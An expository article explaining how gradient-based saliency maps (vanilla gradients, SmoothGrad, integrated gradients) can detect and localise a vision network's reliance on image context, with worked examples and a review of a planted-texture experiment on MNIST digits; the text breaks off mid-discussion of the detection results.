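# Gradient-based saliency maps and a network's dependence on image context

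## What it means for a network to depend on context

A neural network that labels objects in photographs can use the pixels around an object as well as the object's own. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) show this in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* with a photograph of a cow on a road. Their network labelled the animal a horse. When they removed everything except the animal, the network labelled it a cow.

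Gradient-based saliency maps could reveal such effects without editing the picture. A saliency map gives each pixel a number for its influence on the network's output, and a gradient-based map computes that number from the derivative of the output with respect to the pixel. High numbers for the pixels around an object suggest that the network relies on the surroundings. It is harder to establish whether they justify that conclusion, and doing so requires defining a few terms first.

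The context is all the image pixels outside the object being labeled, such as the road, the sky, a second animal, or a watermark in the corner. A network depends on context if its output for the object changes when the context changes and the object does not. The edited cow photograph shows this dependence directly, for one image. Context bias is context dependence that the network learned from a correlation in the training data between a class and its surroundings. Hoyer and colleagues interpret the cow case as context bias, on the grounds that horses are more likely than cows to appear on roads. That is plausible, but the edited photograph alone does not prove it. The label might also have flipped because the road's texture disturbed the network's response to the animal's outline, even if the network had learned no link between roads and horses.

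### Useful and harmful context

An object's surroundings can help identify it. In Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, a person on a bicycle belongs to the class "rider" and a pedestrian to the class "person". The two can look nearly alike from the waist up, but the bicycle distinguishes them. Hoyer and colleagues optimised a mask, which they call grid saliency, to find the smallest part of the context needed to preserve a prediction. For one correctly labelled rider, the mask fell on the motorbike. The same association can also mislead a network. In another street scene, the network labelled the head, arms and shoulders of a pedestrian with a stroller as "rider", and the mask for those body parts fell on the arms and the stroller's handles. Hoyer and colleagues suggest the pose of the arms as one cause and the similarity between stroller and bicycle handles as a possible second.

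Context helps when new pictures resemble the training pictures and hurts when they don't. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) treats object and background as complementary for this reason, and attributes the harm to relying too much on the background when conditions change. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) reported an early example, in which recognition systems handled cows on Alpine pastures correctly but missed cows on beaches or classified them poorly.

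Newer networks still depend on context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models of several designs on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cutting out the object and placing it on a black, white or noisy background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Part of that drop may have occurred because cut-out objects look unusual, although the choice of background made little difference. The reverse test gives stronger evidence. When the object was removed and the gap filled with plausible scenery, six representative models still gave the missing object's class as their top answer in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. Accuracy also fell steadily as Bersch and colleagues pasted objects into scenes that fit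 them less and less.

Both transformers and convolutional networks can depend on context. Transformers, the design behind many current vision models, connect every patch of an image with every other through self-attention, but a network can depend on context without this mechanism. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports that ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network without global self-attention, kept only 66% of its full-image accuracy in an object-retrieval task when given only the object's pixels. A convolutional network computes each value from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, so the area of the image that affects a single value grows with depth. In the deep layers of a ConvNeXt, that area spans much of the picture, so a feature located on the object already contains a summary of the object's surroundings.

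### Scores, gradients and saliency maps

Image classification assigns one label to a whole picture, so someone has to decide which part of the picture is the object and which is context. Semantic segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, marking one region "road" and another "cow", for example. One can then examine the network's output for the cow's pixels and treat the rest of the picture as context.

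In both tasks the network first computes a class score for each class, a plain number without fixed limits. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people commonly read as probabilities. For a class c with score S(c),

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Suppose that only two classes are in play and that the cow on the road gets a score of 3 for "horse" and 2 for "cow". Softmax gives 0.73 for horse and 0.27 for cow. Suppose further that removing the road lowers the horse score to 1 and leaves the cow score at 2. The probabilities swap, and the label with them, although the cow score never moved. An explanation of the cow score would then give the road no importance, while an explanation of the horse score, or of either probability, would. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional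 Networks*, preferred raw scores for a related reason when they generated images typical of a class: a class probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and all others stay fixed. If the derivative at a pixel is 0.02, then raising its brightness by a small amount raises the score by about 0.02 times that amount. Simonyan and colleagues motivate its use as a measure of importance with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

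S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

In a linear model, the size of the weight wᵢ is a natural measure of how much pixel i matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image x₀, with the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀ as its weights. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, yields all of these derivatives in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values in a colour image, and displayed the result as a map.

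"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" makes the mathematical claim that the map ranks pixels by how little they would have to change to affect the score most. It also states an expectation that these pixels will lie on the object. The 2013 ImageNet localisation contest gave this expectation some support. Boxes drawn from the maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike the network behind the maps, was trained on object locations. But the expectation is a problem when looking for context dependence. If a network uses the road to label the cow, a correct map should mark the road, and a viewer who expects it to mark the cow will think the map is bad.

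Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a gradient describes sensitivity to infinitesimal changes, and that treating this sensitivity as "importance" needs its own justification. Context dependence concerns changes of any size, including very large ones such as removing a road from a photograph. The gradient at the original photograph does not necessarily predict how the network's score will change when the road is removed.

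### Dependence, detection and localisation

Three questions about the cow are easy to confuse. The first is whether the network's label for the animal depends on the surroundings, which an experimenter can test without a saliency map by changing the surroundings and checking whether the label changes. The second, detection, is whether someone could have told from the maps alone that the class "horse" has a context bias. This requires the maps of biased classes or models to differ recognisably from those of unbiased ones. The third, localisation, is whether the maps show that the road is responsible, rather than the sky or a fence.

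A method may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. It might assign unusually high saliency to the context of every biased class but spread it evenly over the picture, which would detect the bias without localising it. Or it might mark the road for every network, including those whose labels do not change with the road. Such a map would appear to localise the bias perfectly in the network that has it, but would be useless for telling that network from the others.

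Saliency maps are used to seek information that behavioural tests do not provide. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested convolutional networks on mostly background patches of images from eight agricultural datasets. The networks classified the patches above chance in six of the eight datasets, but the study concludes that such measures cannot identify which visual information the networks used.

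Nobody can grade saliency maps on natural photographs, because which parts of the image a particular network uses is unknown. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) call the ground truth in real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined" for this reason. If a species of bird appears in the training images only among trees, the network may classify it partly by the trees, so the bird's outline is not a reliable standard for grading a map. Human judgement cannot replace the ground truth either. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine X-ray images in which every tumour case has a small cross at the bottom. A map that marks the cross would be right, but a user would probably reject it.

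Zhou and colleagues explain why covering the context one piece at a time, and recording which pieces change the output, can fail to produce a correct answer key. Suppose that either a road or a fence is enough to produce the label "horse". Covering just one of them doesn't change the label, because the other remains. Each therefore looks irrelevant, even though covering both would change the label.

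### Planted biases

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by planting a bias, so that they know beforehand which feature the maps should highlight. They edit the training data so that a chosen feature accompanies a chosen class, train a network on it, and check whether the maps highlight that feature. Hoyer and colleagues paired a background texture with one handwritten digit. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a graded version that uses a block of solid colour at a fixed position, with one colour per class. The proportion of each class's training images containing the block ranges from none to all, and a separate classifier is trained for each proportion.

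A network trained on images whose backgrounds predict the class does not necessarily depend on the background. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) paired dogs and birds with such backgrounds and found that saliency methods highlighted the background. Zhou and colleagues dispute that the background was the only correct feature to highlight. They trained a model on the same data and found that it could classify accurately from the animal alone, from the background alone, or from both. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been as faithful as one that highlighted the background.

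To make a network rely on the planted feature, Zhou and colleagues weaken the link between the label and the rest of the image. In a task with two classes, they keep each training label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the planted feature according to the new label. A network that does not use the feature has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the original picture carries no information about the label, so the ceiling is 50%. A network could beat this ceiling by luck on a finite test set, but the binomial probability of getting 190 or more answers right out of 200 is below one in 10⁴⁰. In one experiment with pairs of similar bird species, 70 of 100 training runs passed 95% accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues judged the maps only for those. The remaining runs had the same kind of planted feature in their data, but the networks had not learned it well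 enough for it to be used to check the maps.

They also caution that the region counted as correct must include every place where a planted feature could have appeared. Suppose images of one class have a watermark at the top edge and images of the other have one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class by the *absence* of a mark at the top, and a map that highlights the empty top edge is then correct.

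In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) test the network more directly. They take images that lack the planted signal and that the network does not assign to the associated class, then add the signal. The share of predictions that switch to that class is the "spurious score". This check is the closest to the definition of context dependence because, when the signal lies outside the object, only the object's surroundings change. Hoyer and colleagues instead checked whether their biased networks lost accuracy on the affected digit in test images without the planted correlation. The classifiers in *Hide and Seek* also showed an accuracy gap, which was close to zero without the coloured blocks and widened as more training images contained them.

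Without such a test, we can't tell whether a map that misses the planted feature is wrong, because the network may not have used that feature. The reference model, a network of the same design trained on data without the bias, needs testing too. Adebayo and colleagues count a network as reliant on a signal if its spurious score is above 0.85, and as normal only if the score stays below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. If a map of a normal network marks the planted signal, they can count it as a false alarm.

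## Computing gradient maps for the context of an object

Once an experimenter has planted a bias and confirmed that the network uses it, they know which part of the context a saliency map should mark. Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all compute a map from the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. Vanilla gradients evaluate the derivative at the image itself, SmoothGrad at noisy copies of it, and integrated gradients at a series of images that blend from a reference image to the original. Each method produces a map of the whole image. Hoyer and colleagues turned such maps into context maps for a single object by adding a few steps before and after the gradient computation.

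A function of one variable is enough to show how much the three methods can disagree. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, use

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The function f equals x below x = 1, where its slope is 1, and stays at 1 above that, where its slope is 0. Suppose that x measures how clearly a road's texture appears in a photograph and that f is the network's score for "horse". At x = 2 the road matters, because removing it (x = 0) would lower the score from 1 to 0.

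### Vanilla gradients

The vanilla gradient map consists of the derivatives at the image itself:

Mᵢ(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂xᵢ,

where S_c is the score of class c and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. The method has no noise level or baseline to set, which makes the map easy to reproduce.

In the example, the function is flat at x = 2, so the vanilla gradient is 0 and the road would look irrelevant. A score that has levelled off in this way is called saturated. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the zero gradient violates a requirement they call sensitivity. Under this requirement, if an image and a reference image differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature should get a nonzero value.

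### SmoothGrad

Gradients also fluctuate. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph a tiny distance in a random direction. The first and last versions looked identical to a person, and the network classified every version in between correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. They reasoned that a local average would mean more than the value at any one point, and proposed

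Mᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂S_c(x + εₖ) / ∂xᵢ.

Each εₖ is an array of random numbers, one per pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The map is the average of the vanilla gradients for n noisy copies of the image, each made by adding a different εₖ.

In the example, a noisy copy of x = 2 has a derivative of 1 if the noise pushes it below 1, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.5, this requires noise more than two standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of 0.023. With very many samples, SmoothGrad therefore gives about 0.02, and with σ = 1 it would give 0.16. With only 25 samples and σ = 0.5, there is a 56% chance that no copy falls below 1 and the result is again exactly 0.

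Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that assign values to input features, that the signed average approximates the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output for an image is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that image. This no longer holds if one takes absolute values before averaging, yet their own formula for SmoothGrad does so. Hoyer and colleagues instead average the signed gradients first and then take the absolute value. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, Sarpong and Commey's formula gives 1 and Hoyer and colleagues' gives 0.

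Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as a fraction of the range of pixel values. They judged maps from the network Inception v3 by eye and found that noise levels of 10% to 20% gave good maps, though the best level depends on the image. They also found that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. Hoyer and colleagues used 15% noise and 25 samples.

Later work found problems with both very weak and stronger noise. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) explains why very weak noise has no effect. Many networks are built from functions like max(0, x), so they are linear within separate regions, and the gradient is constant in each region. If the noise is too weak to move the image out of its region, every noisy copy gives the same gradient. Stronger noise pushes pixels outside the range of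 values that real images can have. For a completely black pixel, this happens in half of all copies at any noise level. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these impossible values, and puts their share as high as 12.6% in one experiment.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients need a baseline x′, a reference image that stands for the absence of any signal. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradients along it, and multiplies the average by the difference between image and baseline:

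IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

With a black baseline, the images along the line are dimmed copies of the photograph, from black at α = 0 to full brightness at α = 1. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at n evenly spaced points on the line.

In the example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by (2 − 0) gives 1, which equals the change in the score between x = 0 and x = 2.

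That agreement is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfy a property called completeness: the values of all pixels add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline,

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S_c(x) − S_c(x′).

To see why, write g(α) for the score at position α along the line. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the score's derivative with respect to pixel i. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), and integrating the sum term by term gives the total of the pixels' integrated gradients.

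Completeness makes it meaningful to add up the values for a group of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that screens molecules. For one molecule, they found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. One could report the contribution of an image's context in the same way.

However, completeness fixes only the total, and different rules can divide that total differently. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 as the evidence from an object, x₂ = 3 as the evidence from its context, and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the object, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over all orders of switching the features from baseline to actual value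 and assigns one half to each. They call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective". Both divisions are complete, so the share credited to the context depends partly on the rule.

#### Steps and baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of its correct value. They recommend comparing the sum with the difference in scores and adding steps if the two don't match. With 25 steps in the example, 12 of the points fall on the slope, so the result is 0.96 instead of 1.

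The baseline is harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for one with a score near zero and no visible signal, and suggest a black image. Goh and colleagues object that a black image is unlike anything in the training data. They also point out that pixels close to black get values close to zero, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is nearly zero. If a network relied on a black road, the map would not show it. Sarpong and Commey consider the black baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred copy of the photograph or an average image. But blurring barely changes a plain sky or an even stretch of asphalt, so with a blurred baseline these areas get little attribution even if the network depends on their colour.

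SmoothTaylor, the method that Goh and colleagues propose, does without a fixed baseline. It starts from Taylor's theorem, by which the score at x is roughly the score at a nearby point z plus the sum of (xᵢ − zᵢ) ∂S_c(z)/∂xᵢ over all pixels. They draw n such points by adding random noise to the image and average the terms for each pixel:

SmoothTaylorᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ (xᵢ − zᵢₖ) ∂S_c(zₖ) / ∂xᵢ.

The points surround the image instead of leading up to it from a baseline. The difference factor varies from point to point, so it moves inside the average. Goh and colleagues show that SmoothTaylor is therefore a special case of SmoothGrad, with each gradient multiplied by the noise before averaging.

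They compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the highest-ranked patches with random noise, one after another, and measuring how quickly the class score fell. Lower numbers mean a faster fall and so a better ranking. On DenseNet121, integrated gradients scored 23.63 with a black baseline and 21.51 with a single random-noise baseline, while SmoothTaylor reached 21.13 at its best fixed setting. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the black baseline. ResNet152 showed the same pattern. Choosing the noise level separately for each image lowered the DenseNet121 figure to 19.55, but the procedure picked the level that minimised this same measure. No one appears to have repeated the comparison on newer networks.

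SmoothTaylor does not solve the saturation problem in the example, where noise of standard deviation 0.5 gives a value of about 0.03. It also gives odd results when the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The noise is positive as often as negative, so the average for every pixel tends to zero as the number of samples grows, however large the pixel's weight.

### From the whole image to a request region

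A segmentation network has an output for every class at every pixel, so there is no single number to differentiate. Hoyer and colleagues first choose a request region R, the output pixels whose prediction they want to explain, and average the output for class c over it:

S(x) = ‖R ∘ f_c(x)‖₁ / ‖R‖₁.

Here f_c(x) is the array of outputs for class c, and R is an array of the same size with 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ∘ denotes entrywise multiplication, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Because the outputs are softmax probabilities, which are never negative, the numerator is the sum of the outputs inside the region. The denominator is the number of pixels in the region, so the ratio is the average output there. Raw class scores would require an ordinary mean, because they can be negative and taking absolute values would turn a very low score into a high one.

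With averaging, a vanilla gradient map for an object of 400 pixels takes one backward pass, while separate maps for every output pixel would take 400. But the averaged map doesn't show which parts of the object depend on the context, and opposite effects can cancel. If brightening a patch of road raises the "horse" probability on a cow's legs and lowers it on the head by the same total amount, the derivative of S with respect to that patch is zero.

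The remaining steps are as follows.

1. Differentiate S with respect to every pixel of the input image, treating R as fixed. Like any gradient, this keeps only the response to very small changes.
2. Apply the chosen method. Vanilla gradients use the derivatives at the image, SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies, and integrated gradients average them over dimmed copies. The averages hide how the response varies from copy to copy.
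3. Take the absolute value for each colour channel and add up the channels. The map then no longer distinguishes context that supports the prediction from context that opposes it.
4. Multiply the map by (1 − R), which sets the object's own pixels to zero. What remains is the context map. It cannot show whether the context mattered more or less than the object did.
5. Smooth the map with a mean filter, which replaces each block of pixels by its average. This removes noise together with any real detail smaller than a block.

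Hoyer and colleagues added the filter partly to match the coarse resolution of grid saliency, their optimised context mask. Their test images measured 64 × 64 pixels, and the filter reduced each map to a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. A block that straddles the edge of the object includes the zeros from step 4 in its average. If the object covers half of a block and the other half has an average saliency of 0.4, the block gets 0.2. Filtering before masking would avoid this dilution but spread saliency from the object into its surroundings.

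Context dependence concerns changes to the context alone, but in step 2 SmoothGrad adds noise to both the object and the context, and integrated gradients dim both together. At 20% brightness, for example, the derivative for a road pixel describes how the network would respond to the road around a cow that is almost invisible.

### Two quantities called integrated gradients

The formula that Hoyer and colleagues use for integrated gradients differs from the original. For each colour channel they compute

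| (1/n) Σₖ ∂S((k/n) x) / ∂xᵢ |,

with k running from 1 to n, and then add up the channels. The baseline is an image of zeros. This is black only if the network's preprocessing leaves black at zero. The formula takes the absolute value of the average gradient, and it omits the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

In the example, it returns 0.5 where the original returns 1. The score changed by 1, so completeness is lost because the value no longer accounts for the change in output. The result also depends on the units of the pixels. Storing the same picture on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes every average gradient 255 times smaller. In the original formula, the factor becomes 255 times larger and cancels this out.

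The two versions can rank pixels in opposite order. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ = 0.1 is a dark strip of road and x₂ = 0.9 is a bright patch of sky. The average gradients are 3 and 1, which puts the road first. Multiplying them by the pixel values gives 0.3 and 0.9, which puts the sky first and adds up to the full score of 1.2. Both rankings are correct, because the first measures how strongly the network responds to each pixel per unit of brightness and the second measures how much each pixel adds to the score in this photograph.

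*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this distinction as one between local attributions, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, and global attributions, which measure a feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline. The version without the factor falls between the two because it measures responsiveness, like a local attribution, but averages it over the whole line from the baseline to the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing local and global attributions separately because they capture different aspects of a network.

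There are reasons not to multiply the gradients by the input. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes this multiplication as a filter that does not depend on the model. Smilkov and colleagues warn that it can turn a sharp edge in the photograph into a sharp edge in the map even when the gradients have none. Leaving it out also means that dark context can appear in the map. The argument for keeping it is that only maps that include it support statements about how much of a score came from the context.

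Hoyer and colleagues' result on how well integrated gradients detect a context bias therefore concerns average absolute gradients. It does not show how the original formula would have performed on the same networks, and results for the original formula do not carry over to this version. Before comparing two papers on "integrated gradients", a reader has to check whether each formula includes the factor and the absolute value.

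The original formula can come closer to the definition of context dependence with a different baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the effect of the baseline with the product x₁x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1. From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign ½ to each feature. From (1, 0), they assign 0 to the first and 1 to the second. If x₁ is the object and x₂ the context, the second baseline keeps the object and removes only its surroundings. For a photograph, this baseline would show the object intact and everything else black. The object then stays fixed along the whole line from baseline to image, and the factor (image minus baseline) is zero there, so all of the attribution lands on the context. By completeness, it adds up to the change in S when the context is blacked out. Running the network on both pictures gives the same total, but the map also divides it among the context pixels.

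### Score, mask, sign and total

Several smaller choices affect all three methods. One is whether to differentiate a raw class score, also called a logit, or a softmax probability. With two classes c and d, the derivative of the probability is

∂P_c/∂xᵢ = P_c (1 − P_c) × (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − ∂S_d/∂xᵢ).

The bracket includes the rival class, which is why the road affected both probabilities in the cow example. The factor in front of the bracket shrinks as the network becomes confident, from about 0.20 at a probability of 0.73 to about 0.01 at 0.99, so the same response in the raw scores produces a map about 20 times fainter at 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues explained the softmax output of their image classifier, and Hoyer and colleagues did the same for segmentation, whereas Sarpong and Commey define their methods for the logit.

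The mask can come from the network's segmentation or from a human annotation. For their digit images, Hoyer and colleagues used the region the network labelled as the digit, which is suitable for explaining that prediction. But if the network misses part of an object, the map treats the missed part as context. They reduced this problem when scoring the maps by counting only pixels outside the digit's true outline. Background pixels that the network had wrongly included in the digit still entered the average as zeros.

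Whether the sign of a gradient is informative depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball that is darker than its background in one photograph and lighter in another. Brightening the ball would weaken the evidence in the first case and strengthen it in the second, so they found absolute values clearer for photographs like those in ImageNet. In pictures where the digits are always white, a positive gradient indicates support for the class. For colour images, the derivatives of each pixel's three channels must also be combined into one value. If they are 0.02, −0.03 and 0.01, the signed sum is 0, the sum of absolute values (used by Hoyer and colleagues) is 0.06, and the largest absolute value (used by Simonyan and colleagues) is 0.03.

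The last step is to summarise the context map as a single number. A total grows with the area of the context, while a mean falls when the same saliency is spread over a larger area. For example, if a watermark accounts for all of the context saliency, with a total of 100, the mean is 0.025 in a wide shot with 4,000 context pixels and 0.1 in a tight crop with 1,000. Hoyer and colleagues' detection score is a mean over the true context, so it also changes with the pixel scale and the network's confidence. Their localisation score is the share of context saliency that falls in a given region, which stays the same if the whole map is multiplied by a constant.

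### Context maps for classifiers

An image classifier already outputs a single score per class, so the averaging step is unnecessary. One computes an ordinary saliency map for the class, multiplies it by (1 − R), and summarises what is left. The only extra input is an object mask, which must come from an annotator or a separate segmentation network.

Part of this procedure is already used to evaluate saliency maps. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a common test that computes the percentage of attribution inside a human-drawn box around the object, on the assumption that a good map concentrates there. They rejected it as a measure of quality because context can contribute to a prediction, as with a cabbage butterfly whose map also marked the leaf. The percentage outside the box, which counts as error in the test, measures context saliency.

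Boxes make crude masks, though. A round object that just fits into a square box covers 79% of it, and the calculation counts the other 21%, which is context, as part of the object. A classifier's score also covers the whole image, so a second horse outside the mask may raise the "horse" score directly. Its saliency will then count as context even if the network never used it to recognise the first horse. With a segmentation network, S covers only the first horse's output pixels, so the second horse appears in the map only if it affects the label there.

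### Reporting the choices

Because so many settings change what a map measures, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for authors and reviewers of studies that use attribution methods. No standards body has adopted it. The first seven items concern the computation. For the integrated-gradients context maps that Hoyer and colleagues made of their digit images, those entries would be as follows.

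| Checklist item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | A U-Net segmentation network; softmax probability of the digit's class, averaged over the region the network labelled as that digit |
| Features and display | Single pixels; absolute values; object set to zero; averages of 16 × 16 blocks |
| Baseline | Image of zeros |
| Meaning of "absent" | Whole image dimmed towards the baseline, object included |
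| Path | Straight line |
| Mathematical guarantees | No completeness |
| Approximation | 25 steps, no random sampling |

The last three items cover evidence that the map can be trusted. The first is a sanity check, such as replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and confirming that the map changes. The second consists of measurements of how faithful the map is to the network's behaviour and how stable it is under small changes to the image. The third is a list of the known ways the method can fail in the given setting.

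The checklist applies to attribution in general and has no separate item for an object mask. For a context map, the source of the mask belongs under the first item because it determines which output the map explains. The source of the mask and the order of masking and filtering also belong under the second item because they determine which pixels count as context.

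## Detecting and localising a planted background texture

In 2019, Hoyer and colleagues tested these context maps on artificial images in which they paired one handwritten digit with one background texture. They compared their optimised context mask with vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and their variant of integrated gradients.

### The images

Every image is greyscale, measures 64 × 64 pixels and contains one digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One texture fills the digit's shape, and two more fill the background, one in the upper half and one in the lower half. All textures come from a pool of 25, and each image uses random crops from larger pictures of them, so the same texture looks slightly different every time. The network has to assign each pixel to one of 11 classes, the ten digits and the background.

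In the unbiased version of the data, every texture is equally likely to appear with every digit. In the biased versions, one digit always has a particular texture in a randomly chosen half of its background. Under a strong bias, no other digit has that texture. Under a weak bias, other digits have it as often as they have any other texture.

A rough calculation shows how well the texture predicts the digit. Suppose the biased digit is the 2, all ten digits are equally common, and each half of an ordinary background gets one of the 25 textures with equal probability. Under a weak bias, about 8% of the images of any other digit then contain the texture. An image with the texture shows a 2 with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 58%, compared with 10% for an image picked at random. Under a strong bias, the probability is 100%. Under either bias, an image without the texture never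 shows a 2.

Hoyer and colleagues created 500 biased training sets, one for each combination of five textures, ten digits, two bias strengths and five random seeds. Each training set has 50,000 images, and each test set has 1,000. The main results come from a U-Net, a segmentation network that compresses an image into coarse features and then expands these into a label for every pixel. Its compressing part, or backbone, was VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers.

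### Evidence that the networks learned the bias

Hoyer and colleagues checked whether the biased networks used the texture by running them on the unbiased test images, where a 2 has its special texture only about 8% of the time, and comparing the results with those of a reference model.

They measured accuracy as intersection over union (IoU). For the class "2", this is the number of pixels that belong to a 2 and the network labels "2", divided by the number that belong to a 2, that the network labels "2", or both. Suppose a 2 covers 400 pixels, and the network labels 300 of them "2" and the other 100 "7". If it labels no other pixels "2", the IoU for "2" is 300/400 = 0.75.

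The IoU of the biased digit was clearly lower than in the reference model, and a strong bias lowered it more than a weak one. The size of the drop depended mostly on the digit and was stable across the five textures.

A network that recognised the 2 by its shape alone should not have got worse when the background changed. Unfamiliarity with the other textures is an unlikely explanation, because the biased networks were trained with those textures around the other nine digits and in the second half of the background of every 2. Further evidence is that a bias towards the 9 also lowered the IoU of the 4. In the unbiased test images, a 4 sometimes appears on the 9's texture, so a shape that resembles a 9 is on a background that the network associates with the 9. If the texture had merely been unfamiliar, IoU should have fallen similarly for all the other digits, but it fell mostly for those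 that look similar to the biased one.

The networks had therefore learned the bias, but they may not have used the texture in every image. The digit's shape always identifies it in these data, unlike the original pictures in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels. A network might recognise a neatly written 2 by its shape and use the texture only for a sloppy one. A map with no context saliency would then be correct for the neat 2. Placing the same digit on two different backgrounds and comparing the outputs would show whether the network used the texture for that digit, and such pairs are easy to make with a stencil. The published check instead compares averages over many images.

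### Detection

The context bias detection score, or CBD, is the average saliency over the true context:

CBD = ‖C ∘ M‖₁ / ‖C‖₁.

M is the context map. C is 1 for every pixel outside the digit's true outline and 0 inside it, so the numerator adds up the saliency in the context and the denominator counts the context's pixels. Hoyer and colleagues averaged the score over the test images of each digit, the five textures and the five seeds. They used test images with the same bias as the training images because unbiased ones are often impossible to collect in practice.

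The averages form a grid. Each row stands for the networks biased towards one digit, each column stands for the digit whose maps were scored, and an extra row holds the reference model. If a method detects the bias, the cells on the diagonal, where the scored digit is the biased one, should stand out. Comparing cells along a row contrasts the biased digit with other digits in the same network, while comparing cells down a column contrasts the same digit across networks, including the reference model. The published grids show scores as colours without numbers, so readers can see which scores are higher but not by exactly how much.

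#### Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad

Neither method detected the bias reliably. For both, the biased digit's score varied widely with the texture and was higher than the unbiased digits' scores for some textures and lower for others. Averaged over the five textures, the biased digit's score did not stand out.

Suppose a biased digit scores 0.9 with one texture and 0.3 with another, while an unbiased digit scores 0.6. The biased digit's average is also 0.6, so averaging across textures would hide the bias. Separate results for each texture would not help in practice, because someone checking a network has only the one texture in its training data. With the first texture they would correctly suspect a bias, but with the second they would conclude that the network relies less on context for this digit than for others.

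The networks learned a similar bias with all five textures, but the saliency maps responded to it differently. IoU on unbiased images dropped by about the same amount for each texture, which is evidence against the possibility that the networks learned the bias with some textures and ignored it with others. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the variation in the maps to the saliency methods' sensitivity to fine, high-contrast patterns.

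The result depends heavily on the texture, and five textures are a small sample. With five others, the averages for vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad might have been above or below those for unbiased digits. The finding that the direction of the difference changes with the texture is more robust than the finding that the average difference is negligible, because a few textures are enough to show that the direction can change.

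#### Integrated gradients and the optimised mask

Integrated gradients did better. Biased digits scored high, and their scores indicated the bias about as well as those of the optimised mask and depended much less on the texture. But unbiased digits scored high too, so a user would have to decide how high a score must be to count as evidence of bias.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unbiased digits score between 0.5 and 0.7, a strongly biased digit scores 0.8 and a weakly biased one 0.65. A threshold of 0.75 detects the strong bias without false alarms but misses the weak one. A threshold of 0.6 detects both but also flags some unbiased digits. Choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing how unbiased digits score, but a user who doubts the network does not know which digits are unbiased. Hoyer and colleagues consider the choice particularly difficult for weakly biased data.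 They did not report how often any particular threshold would have given the right answer, so the seriousness of the difficulty is unclear.
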